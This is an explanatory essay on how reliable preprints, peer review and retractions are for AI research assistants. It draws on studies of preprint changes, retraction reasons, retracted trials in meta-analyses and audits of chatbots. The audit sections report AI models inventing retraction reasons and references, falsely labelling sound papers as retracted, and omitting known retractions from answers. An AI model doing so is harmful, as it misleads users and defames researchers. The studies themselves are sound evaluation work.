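If peer review corrected many serious errors, preprints should often change before a journal publishes them. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv with the versions journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four people marked every meaningful change in the abstracts. A main conclusion had changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes that altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion, and the rest had no meaningful changes.

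In clinical research, a changed number could affect treatment. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, compared 547 clinical studies first posted on medRxiv in September 2020 with their journal versions. The interpretation was the same or similar in 96.2% of pairs. The main numerical results matched exactly in 81.1%, and most of the rest pointed in the same direction and agreed on statistical significance. One of the researchers had co-founded medRxiv. The team also used the latest preprint version posted before acceptance, which may already have included changes that reviewers had asked for.

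Zeraatkar and colleagues (2022) found no important discrepancies between the preprint and journal reports of 74 COVID-19 trials, according to Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*. In their own comparison of COVID-19 trials, Davidson and colleagues found that the estimated treatment effects barely changed. However, *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, a review that began with 152 trial preprints, found that most of those that reached a journal differed substantially from the published article in their outcomes, analysis, sample size or results, although the main conclusion usually stayed the same.

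A preprint may hardly change in review because it was already sound or because the reviewers missed its errors. The climate paper kept both its 19% estimate and the Uzbek data when it went from preprint to *Nature*. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, so missed errors must explain some of the agreement between preprints and published versions. These comparisons therefore can't establish that preprints are reliable, but they do suggest that an assistant using a preprint that later appears in a journal will usually report the same conclusion as one that waits for the published version.

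Replicating claims from preprints would be a more direct test. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge 100 such claims, and the paper's supplementary information covers 35 replication studies. With so few replications, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The sample could therefore reveal only a very large gap between these preprints and SCORE's journal articles, and any gap might be due to the rushed research or the unusual subject rather than the lack of review.

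### The preprints that drop out

Comparisons of preprints with their journal versions leave out preprints that no journal published, which may well be worse than the rest. In the review of 152 COVID-19 trial preprints, small trials and trials at high risk of bias were less likely to reach a journal. Zeraatkar and colleagues found no such link, but they had fewer pairs.

How much this matters depends on how many preprints are missing. Janda and colleagues found that journals had published 77% of the 1,399 new preprints from September 2020 within two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main claim is right in 60% of the published preprints and 30% of the unpublished ones. The figure for all the preprints is then 53%. Even if the main claim were wrong in every unpublished preprint, the overall figure would be 46%, so including the missing preprints can lower the 60% by at most 14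 points.

In Zeraatkar and colleagues' sample, only 42% of the preprints had a journal version. The same assumptions would then give 43% for the whole set, or 25% if every unpublished preprint were wrong. Brierley and colleagues' sample is even less informative about preprints in general. Journals had published only about 3% to 4% of the preprints on the two servers at the time, so the comparison covers those that were published fastest.

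When a preprint is new, no one knows whether it will reach a journal, so the figure for the whole set applies. The assistant can update that figure as the preprint ages. On medRxiv, half of the papers that reached a journal did so within six months, and three-quarters within eight. A clinical preprint that still has no journal version after two years belongs to the remaining 23%, and in the example its claim would have only a 30% chance of being right.

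### What a missing journal version can mean

Those remaining preprints have different histories. Cortes and Lawrence knew which papers NeurIPS had rejected in 2014, and they traced 680 of the 1,264. Journals and other conferences had published 427 of these, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, and 76 were online as PDFs with no sign of where they had appeared, if anywhere. So at least a third of the rejected papers later gained the label "peer reviewed", and the 177 on arXiv looked exactly like papers that had never been submitted.

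Some rejections are public. In 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers on the website OpenReview and let rejected authors choose to publish theirs. Most other venues leave no public trace of a rejection.

Since 2023, editors at the journal *eLife* have chosen which preprints to send for review and then published each one with the reviews and a short assessment of the work's importance and the strength of its evidence. The authors can revise, but *eLife* does not accept or reject the paper after review. MetaROR, a platform for research about research, works similarly. In September 2026 it posted an editorial assessment, two reviews and an author response for *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026), a preprint by Villaseñor and Nax. MetaROR's recommended citation still points to the preprint server, so an assistant that followed it could easily classify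 the paper as unreviewed.

| What happened | What an assistant can usually see | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| No review yet | A recent preprint with no journal version | Almost no discount |
| Rejected | The same, or a journal version from a later attempt | A modest discount if the rejection is known |
| Never submitted | An old preprint with no journal version | Depends on whether authors in the field normally submit |
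| Reviewed in public with no verdict | A preprint with reviews and an assessment | Use what the reviewers wrote |

A strict filter handles papers in the last row badly. Requiring journal acceptance excludes work that experts have examined and praised in public, while admitting anything with reviews attached lets in papers whose reviewers found the evidence inadequate. An assistant that reads the assessment avoids both mistakes and learns more than it would from acceptance alone.

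### Should review come before publication?

Heesen and Bright argue that peer review should normally happen in public, after publication. Authors would post papers when they thought them ready, and journals could select from work that was already public. Heesen and Bright consider the likely effects of abolishing review before publication one at a time. Where the evidence supports a confident judgement, they find the effects either good, such as faster sharing of results, or neutral, and so they conclude that the change is the better choice on present evidence.

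Studies of review quality support the critics of peer review. Reviewers missed most major errors, and NeurIPS committees would have rejected half of each other's choices, so review does not provide the guarantee that might justify months of delay. But the committees did agree more than chance would predict, and their scores had some success in picking out weak papers. Review may also have benefits that nobody has measured well, and the critics' argument gives these little weight.

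One reply to Heesen and Bright is that the present system may help avoid bias. NeurIPS, for example, hides authors' names from reviewers, whereas anyone who opens a preprint sees who wrote it and where they work. But bias may be the smaller problem. On H1 Connect, where ratings are signed and the papers are already public, gender and the region where authors and experts worked explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

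Lack of attention may be a more serious problem. At NeurIPS in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors first saw the reviews. Among the 547 medRxiv preprints that Janda and colleagues compared, the median number of public comments was zero and the maximum was six. Arvan and colleagues argue that many readers would judge papers better than a few reviewers, but this requires many readers to take part. Heesen and Bright could answer that people don't comment on preprints because journals will organise a review anyway, and that abolishing journal review would free up reviewers' time. They may be right, but an assistant has to judge papers by the scrutiny they get now. It should credit a preprint for public criticism the paper has withstood, but not merely for being open to criticism.

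### Papers written with AI

Language models are making both preprint and peer-reviewed status harder to interpret. Reviewers and readers have long taken clear, sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied preprints from three large servers and found that researchers who used language models posted more papers, and that complex writing was becoming an unreliable sign of merit. One benefit is that researchers who are not native English speakers now lose less credit for their prose. But an assistant that judges papers by their content must now be careful not to reward fluency, which almost any paper can have.

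Submissions to arXiv are also rising fast, and on 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap and says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits only how many papers each person can submit, so a paper posted under it has not passed any extra test of quality.

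Growth alone need not make review worse, since NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments with no obvious change in how often its committees disagreed. But NeurIPS gained reviewers along with submissions, and an AI system that writes papers doesn't add any reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so an assistant may be able to work out which papers STOC did not accept.

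If many of the additional papers are weak, an assistant should give any new claim a lower starting probability, whether or not it has been reviewed. Suppose the share of new papers with true claims drops from 40% to 25%. Acceptance with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 then raises a claim's probability to only 33%, which is lower than an unreviewed claim's probability before the drop. Longer queues at journals would also mean that more preprints lack a journal version because nobody has got to them yet. The assistant should then apply a smaller discount for being unreviewed, even as it becomes more cautious about new papers in general.

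Some AI-written preprints are substantial. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on open problems in mathematics and related fields. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

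One day is too short to check 722 proofs, except those a computer has already verified, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Still, the correction was quick, whereas the climate paper was in *Nature* for almost 20 months before its retraction. A single wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, which shows why an assistant shouldn't count related AI-written papers as independent support for one another. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a history file in its online repository, so an assistant that had saved the manuscripts on the first day would need to check the repository again to learn of them.

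## What a retraction says about a finding

OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts because the proofs in them failed. Journals retract papers for many other reasons, some of which have little to do with whether the finding is true. An assistant should therefore decide how much to lower its belief in the finding based on why the paper was retracted.

### Corrections, withdrawals and removals

JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, a guide for journal editors, recommends a correction when the main findings hold despite an error. In November 2026, the US National Academies delayed a report on this subject by five days because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names. Their *Statement on Publication of New Report on Maintaining the Reliability* (2026) explains that the references were genuine and still supported the text. An expression of concern can end in a retraction,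 a correction or no action, according to a summary of COPE's guidance by Library Learning Space, a news site for librarians.

In journal publishing, a withdrawal usually means the author pulls a paper before it is published. A preprint is already public, so withdrawing it is more like a retraction, except that the author may decide alone. The Retraction Watch database also lists preprint withdrawals, according to Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?* (2026).

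Removal goes further than retraction, because the publisher takes the text down. In 2026 an Elsevier journal removed two 42-year-old papers on cesium as a cancer treatment, Retraction Watch reported. Oppenlaender (2026) reports in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that the computing society ACM keeps removed papers in a "dark archive" that outsiders can't inspect. An assistant that looks for a removed paper may find only a dead link, while old copies elsewhere carry no warning.

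Publishers also use these notices differently. Oppenlaender found that expressions of concern made up 27% of the database's entries for SAGE but only 0.2% of those for Hindawi. Retractions can also be reversed. Across ten publishers, 98 entries recorded a journal reinstating a paper it had retracted.

### What the reason implies

The Retraction Watch database has 111 codes for retraction reasons, and one paper can have several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 40% chance of being true before anyone tests it. A study then reports a positive result, which an honest study would get 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 67%. The journal later retracts the study.

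If the authors fabricated the data, they could have reported the same result whether or not the claim was true. The ratio is then 1, and belief returns to 40%. The claim has lost its support, but nobody has shown it to be false. An assistant that read "retracted" as "wrong" would go below 40% and might tell the user that the opposite is true. Going lower is justified only by further evidence, such as investigators finding that the authors ran the study, got a negative result and altered it.

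After an **honest error**, the assistant should use the corrected result, as with the climate paper's 17%. If no one can repair the analysis, belief goes back to 40%, as it does for fabrication. Retraction Watch's *‘My egregious delay’* (2022) describes a cell biology paper that *Science Signaling* retracted after a university found duplication and mislabelling but no misconduct. Good faith doesn't make mislabelled data usable. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that editors judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into misconduct, and an assistant should do the same.

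**Plagiarism** is different because the copied result may be sound. The original paper still supports the claim, so belief can stay at 67%. However, an assistant that had counted the original and the copy as two independent studies would have reached 86%, and it should return to 67%.

With **faked peer review**, the paper loses any credit it had for passing review, and its data become suspect. If half of such papers contain invented data that always show a positive result, positive results appear 80% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The ratio drops to 1.33 and belief to 47%. Faked review and suspect data can occur together. In April 2026, Retraction Watch reported that BMJ had retracted most of a special issue for "compromised" peer review and "improbable device use".

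A study done without proper consent may have accurate measurements, so belief in its finding can stay at 67%, although there may be ethical reasons not to use the data. Belief can also stay at 67% in most authorship disputes, which JAMS says editors should handle with a correction if nobody doubts the findings. If nobody can establish who wrote the paper, the assistant should be about as suspicious as it is of faked review, because there may be no one who can vouch for the data.

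Papers are sometimes retracted even though the authors did nothing wrong. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Baas (2025) added retractions to a database of highly cited scientists but left out those clearly not due to author error and those where the paper had been republished. An assistant that finds a retraction should therefore also look for a newer version.

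*Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It* (Jamieson, 2025) cites a 2018 analysis in *Science* in which nearly 40% of retraction notices mentioned no fraud or other misconduct. For clinical trials, though, the most likely reason for retraction is a problem with the data, which the database records for 71% of the trials in the largest study of retracted trials' effects. If a trial's notice gives no reason, an assistant should assume the data are unusable until it learns otherwise.

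### How many, and how late

Retraction Watch says its database held over 68,000 retractions by November 2026, up from 38,000 in January 2023. That is still a tiny share of the literature. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021 and found about 31,000 retractions. Journals had retracted 0.12% of the papers published in 2021, and the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites an annual rate above 0.2% for 2022.

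These rates depend heavily on what publishers decide to investigate. Oppenlaender's figures range from 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. Retraction Watch told a committee of the US Congress that Wiley bought Hindawi and then retracted 11,000 of its papers, which caused the worldwide spike around 2023. According to the *2025 Annual report* of RetractBASE, a Spanish database of retractions, retraction notices at Elsevier's journal *Heliyon* rose from 24 in 2024 to 612 in 2025. A high rate can mean that a publisher accepted bad papers, later searched for them, or both. An assistant that marked publishers down for every retraction would favour those that never search for bad papers.

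Venturini and colleagues put the median time from publication to retraction at 2.0 years for the last decade, but some cases take far longer. One BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns about it. It is harder to tell how much of the delay is the journal's fault, because journals rarely disclose when they learned of a problem, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' study. One estimate puts the median time from a complaint to a journal's first correction at 22 months. The National Academies want most cases resolved within 25 weeks.

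A problem with a paper can be public months before the paper's status changes. If a user asks about the paper during that time, an assistant should mention any serious published criticism, even though a status check would show no problem.

### Retracted trials in medical evidence

By the time a journal retracts a paper, others have often built on it. In medicine, researchers gather the studies on a question in a systematic review and often combine their results into a single estimate through meta-analysis. The VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), measured how much retracted trials had affected these estimates. The team searched everything that cited 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They exactly reproduced 3,902 of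 the meta-analyses, then reran each one with the same methods but without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of effect changed by more than 50% | 15.7% |

One review pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery and found that patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which showed no clear difference. The retracted trials had supplied nearly all the evidence that granisetron was better, but the remaining three were too few to show that it wasn't.

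The percentages in the table don't measure how often retracted trials were wrong, because removing sound trials would also change some results, especially in a small meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues found that removing retracted trials had larger effects in meta-analyses with fewer trials. With ten studies, the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high as with twenty or more. In the typical meta-analysis, one study in six had been retracted.

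This may help explain why other studies found less damage. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Fanelli and colleagues, which found that retractions had little influence on 50 meta-analyses. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, Possamai and colleagues (2025) looked at reviews in leading general medical journals and found that statistical significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

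Xu and colleagues' comparison can't show whether trials retracted for bad data distorted meta-analyses more than other retracted trials did. They report almost no difference, but their figures for trials without data problems appear to be a copying error. Those figures are identical, including the confidence intervals, to the ones for all meta-analyses of treatment benefits, a group more than three times as large.

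The effects also reached the guidance doctors use. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed substantially, and found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on them, although not always on the affected result. An assistant that cites a respected review or guideline can therefore pass on a retracted result without fetching the retracted paper. If nobody has corrected the review, looking up its DOI won't reveal the problem, so the assistant would have to check the trials the review includes.

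### How notices get lost

Of the 847 reviews, 38% were published after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included, so their authors could have known. Only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*. Retraction Watch reported that just over 400 US patents cite retracted papers, as do Wikipedia articles. Recent citations to a paper are therefore poor evidence that it has not been retracted.

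Software could catch many of these cases. The Retraction Watch database supplies the retraction alerts in the reference managers EndNote, Papers and Zotero, and in the library tool LibKey. It also feeds OpenAlex, a large open index of research that many programs use. This makes the data easy to get, but these tools can all miss the same retraction, so an assistant that checks three of them and finds nothing may have checked only one source.

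OpenAlex records retraction as a yes or no, so a program that reads only this field can't tell plagiarism from fabrication. To find the reason, an assistant has to check the Retraction Watch record or the notice itself. After Wiley bought Hindawi, Hindawi DOIs moved to Wiley in Crossref's records, so a program that weights papers by publisher may credit an old Hindawi paper with Wiley's reputation.

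Retraction databases don't always agree. RetractBASE lists 1,095 retracted articles in *PLOS ONE* alone, while Oppenlaender's count from the Retraction Watch database gives 1,080 for all PLOS journals combined. The gap is small, and the two may use different rules for what to include. RetractBASE also stores each retraction notice as a separate record, which brings its total for *PLOS ONE* to 2,191. A program that counted every record as a retracted paper would double the number of retractions.

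The NISO guidelines are meant to reduce such inconsistencies, but they are voluntary, so an assistant's designers can't assume that a publisher has followed them. Checking more than one independent source is safer, and a retraction listed in any of them is worth following up.

### When there is no retraction

Finding no retraction is very weak evidence that a paper is sound, because journals retract so few papers. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), an essay from the University of Regensburg, puts the unreliable share of the unretracted literature at 40% to over 80%. That estimate depends heavily on what counts as unreliable, and journals don't normally retract a paper just because a later study failed to replicate it. But the weakness of the evidence hardly depends on the exact share. Suppose 4,000 of every 10,000 papers are unreliable and journals retract 12 of them. Among the 9,988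 that remain, 39.9% are unreliable, compared with 40% before. If only 300 of the 10,000 were unreliable, the share would fall from 3% to 2.9%.

The lack of a retraction means more if people have examined the paper closely and the journal has had time to act, but even then it can mislead. Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024) describes 11 papers that the University of Maryland reported to journals in 2021, after its investigation found duplicated, fabricated and falsified data. Three years later the journals had retracted two and corrected three, and the other six were unresolved, so a check for retractions would have missed nine of the 11.

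How readily the publisher retracts papers also matters. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". Its digital library opened in 1997, yet Oppenlaender found no ACM retraction before 2020, and 98% of its 354 retractions relate to a single incident. For an ACM paper outside that incident, the lack of a retraction is almost no evidence that the finding is sound.

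## How AI assistants handle retracted papers

Anyone who checks can usually find out whether a journal has retracted a paper. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether AI assistants tell users about retractions, and many of the assistants did so unreliably. Some models apparently had no information about the retraction. Some tools did not look it up, or had the notice but left it out of the answer, and some models made up the details. These failures need different fixes, but users can rarely tell from the answer alone why it omits a retraction.

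### Rating papers without mentioning the retraction

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the titles and abstracts of 217 papers. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and the others included corrected papers and papers under an expression of concern. The team chose the cases with the most attention online, to maximize the chance that the model's training data covered the problems. They asked the model to rate each paper's quality 30 times on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged at least three stars, which means "internationally excellent".

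The team did not ask outright whether a paper had been retracted, "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. This makes the test realistic, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to mention it. For two other papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notices instead of the abstracts, and the model gave them averages of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. It may have been reacting to the retractions, although a notice contains no research to rate and would probably have scored badly anyway.

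The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. In about two-thirds of its answers, the model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. It called the claim false in 1%. Some of the positive answers may be right, since a retracted claim can still be true. But the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, which rests on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012.

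The model consistently doubted only five of the claims, and three of those were about COVID-19 and either ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. It may have learned from the public debate over these topics, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about them. Neither would help with a retracted paper on a subject that drew less public debate.

### Not knowing

Thelwall later asked three models directly whether 161 papers from the same collection had been retracted. Anyone can download these models and run them without web access. All the papers had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B 19.

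All three models recognised the same 14 papers, and none recognised any of 125 others. Independent guessing at the same rates would have produced fewer than one paper that all three recognised. The models had evidently retained something about a small group of retractions, perhaps the ones that came up most often in their training data.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 papers from eight journals of the publisher MDPI, nearly all of them not retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called papers retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, a rate of 0.06%. Given the full text, they did so in 55 of about 49,000. Nearly half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer.

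Given titles and abstracts, the three models together labeled 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the others as retracted, so the likelihood ratio for a "retracted" label is about 260. The ratio for a "not retracted" label is 0.85, which is almost no evidence that a paper is in good standing. Even a "retracted" label needs checking, because retractions are rare. If journals have retracted 12 papers in every 10,000, the label raises the probability that a randomly chosen paper has been retracted from 0.12% to only about 24%. The true figure is probably lower, since Thelwall measured recognition on famous cases. A lookup takes so little effort that checking the label seems wiser than ignoring it, which Thelwall suggests users can safely do.

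The models missed surprisingly many of these retractions, which had probably appeared several times in their training data. The prompt's instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may be partly responsible. A common reason for answering "no" was that the text provided did not indicate a retraction, so the models may have searched the prompt for a notice instead of using what they had learned.

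How models store information may also affect whether they recognize a retraction. A news story may describe the scandal and name the researchers without quoting the paper's title or abstract, while many copies of the abstract circulate without a retraction notice. To answer correctly, the model has to connect the abstract to the paper and the paper to the scandal. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) lists questions that require two linked facts among the weaknesses that have lessened but persist in newer models.

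Thelwall's results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the models had not retained information about most retractions. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by describing each paper to a model in several ways, such as by its abstract, its authors or the scandal it caused. A model that identified a paper as retracted from the scandal but not from the abstract would have the information without linking it to the abstract.

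### Inventing a reason

Even when the models recognised a retraction, their detailed explanations were usually wrong. Gemma 3 correctly flagged a paper on superconductivity near room temperature as retracted, but gave data fabrication and poor reproducibility as the reasons. According to *Nature*'s notice, the paper misdescribed where its materials came from and how the team measured and processed the data. The notice also mentions doubts about the electrical resistance data, but does not allege fabrication. An assistant that gets the reason wrong may lower its confidence in a finding by the wrong amount or falsely accuse researchers of fraud.

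In one of the false accusations, a model wrote a retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper. The notice had the wrong journal, an incomplete DOI, and an allegation that text, equations and figures were copied. Thelwall's prompt had a space for the notice, to be filled in "if relevant", which may have encouraged the model to produce one. Designers can prevent this by letting an assistant give a reason for a retraction only when it has fetched the notice and can quote it.

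False accusations were much more common in a test that included authors' names. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's list of most-retracted authors. Another 50 were papers of his that remained in good standing, and the other 32 were by different researchers called J. Boldt.

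On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly listed as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of papers by his namesakes. Even if they had found exactly half, about a quarter of the Boldt papers they flagged (9 of 34) would have been in good standing. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation, which is a reason to check a paper but not evidence that a journal has retracted it. The question also implied that some of the papers had been retracted, which may have encouraged guessing.

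When the team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had become vaguer, with phrases such as "worth double-checking". Metze told Retraction Watch that this hedging is useless in practice. It leaves all the checking to the user, but it is still better than a confident false accusation. An assistant with web access could do the checking itself.

### Not checking

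An assistant that can search doesn't have to rely on memory. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked each question twice.

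| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in topic answers without warning (of 15) | Score changed on repeating (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

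With only 15 papers, ChatGPT 5's success rate of 53% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the order of the general-purpose tools means little. The three research tools' scores of zero are more striking. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools use their own databases and don't regularly update them from sources such as PubMed. The scoring may also have lowered their results, since two of the five questions concern a paper's history, not its topic. If only the answers about the topic are counted, Consensus and ScienceOS did no worse than Claude and Perplexity.

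A tool could also score well on topic answers by luck, because it can't return a retracted paper that its database lacks. The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying "retracted" counted as wrong.

A test by MIT Technology Review journalists gives better evidence about the cause. In June 2025, they asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus then began using retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In a retest on the same papers in August, it cited five.

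Consensus gave inconsistent answers in Labenbacher and colleagues' test, but a fall from 18 to 5 is too large for that inconsistency to explain. Most likely, the tool had previously lacked the data. The other companies had done less by September 2025. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted and was still adding other sources, while Ai2 said its tool did not detect retractions automatically. Perplexity replied only that it does not claim to be 100% accurate.

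### Knowing but not saying

A system can also retrieve a retraction notice but fail to mention it in its output. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, the MSK Library, which serves a New York cancer hospital, describes looking up a retracted article in Elicit. The plain-text view had the word "RETRACTED" throughout, and the linked PDF had a watermark on every page, but Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction.

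*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots warn that a paper has been retracted. The researchers took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" In early 2025 they put these questions to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each question practically asks for the retracted paper, so a chatbot that names it is at fault only if it leaves out the warning.

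| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Did not mention it | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 28 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 37 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

The paper reports 47 warnings for ChatGPT in its text but 46 in its table, and one passage says that Grok used 53 retracted papers, while the figure elsewhere is 69. Chauhan's later essay *Dead Science Walking* (2026) reports that the three models used 84 of the 93 papers. That appears to be the number used by at least one model, since ChatGPT used 74, Grok used 69, and both used 59 of the same papers (74 + 69 − 59 = 84).

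When ChatGPT mentioned a retraction, it also explained the reason and advised caution, so it could give a suitable warning. It did this for about 62% of the retracted papers it used, and Grok did so for 46%. The results don't show whether the models had seen a retraction notice in the remaining cases. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but this isn't evidence that it avoids them, because it rarely found real papers. It invented a reference for each of the 20 unretracted comparison papers. None of the three models wrongly called a comparison paper retracted.

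If the system already has a paper's retraction notice, more retraction data won't help. Its designers need to store the retraction status separately from the paper's text and show it next to every citation, including in summaries and tables.

### Whether newer models do better

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these audits. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that the effect had largely disappeared, and another 34% as weakened. In one expired finding, from 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, so DeepSeek-V3's 82 invented references are a poor guide to current models.

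A model that stops inventing references won't necessarily cite fewer retracted papers. It will cite more real papers, including some retracted ones unless something checks for them. In Yao and colleagues' test, ChatGPT was the best at finding real papers and so also used the most retracted ones.

There is little recent evidence on how AI assistants handle retracted papers. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper retracted in April 2017 and called it peer reviewed. When they asked for an article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response, it offered as the "one authoritative citation" a paper retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. The first retraction was over nine years old, so the model's training cutoff can't explain why ChatGPT didn't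 mention it. But McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version or say how many questions they tried, so their examples show only that the problem still occurs. Nobody appears to have published a large audit of the models released in late 2026.

The older audits have other limitations. Labenbacher and colleagues used only free versions, and paid ones may search more thoroughly. Most of the papers they tested were medical, and Yao and colleagues tested papers from a single field. Several audits also used famous retractions, which models and databases are more likely to have on record than obscure ones.

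### Scoring an answer's citations

Future audits would be easier to compare if they used the same measure. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that do research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer has no supporting citations, the bottom of the fraction is set to 1.

Suppose an answer about vaccine safety cites ten papers to support its claims. Two have been retracted, and the answer warns about only one of them, so the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The answer also mentions Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper to explain how the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism began. This is a historical mention, so it doesn't affect the score. If the answer had instead cited Wakefield's paper without a warning as evidence that the vaccine causes autism, two of its eleven supporting citations would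 be retracted and unflagged, and the score would fall to 1 − 2/11 ≈ 0.82.

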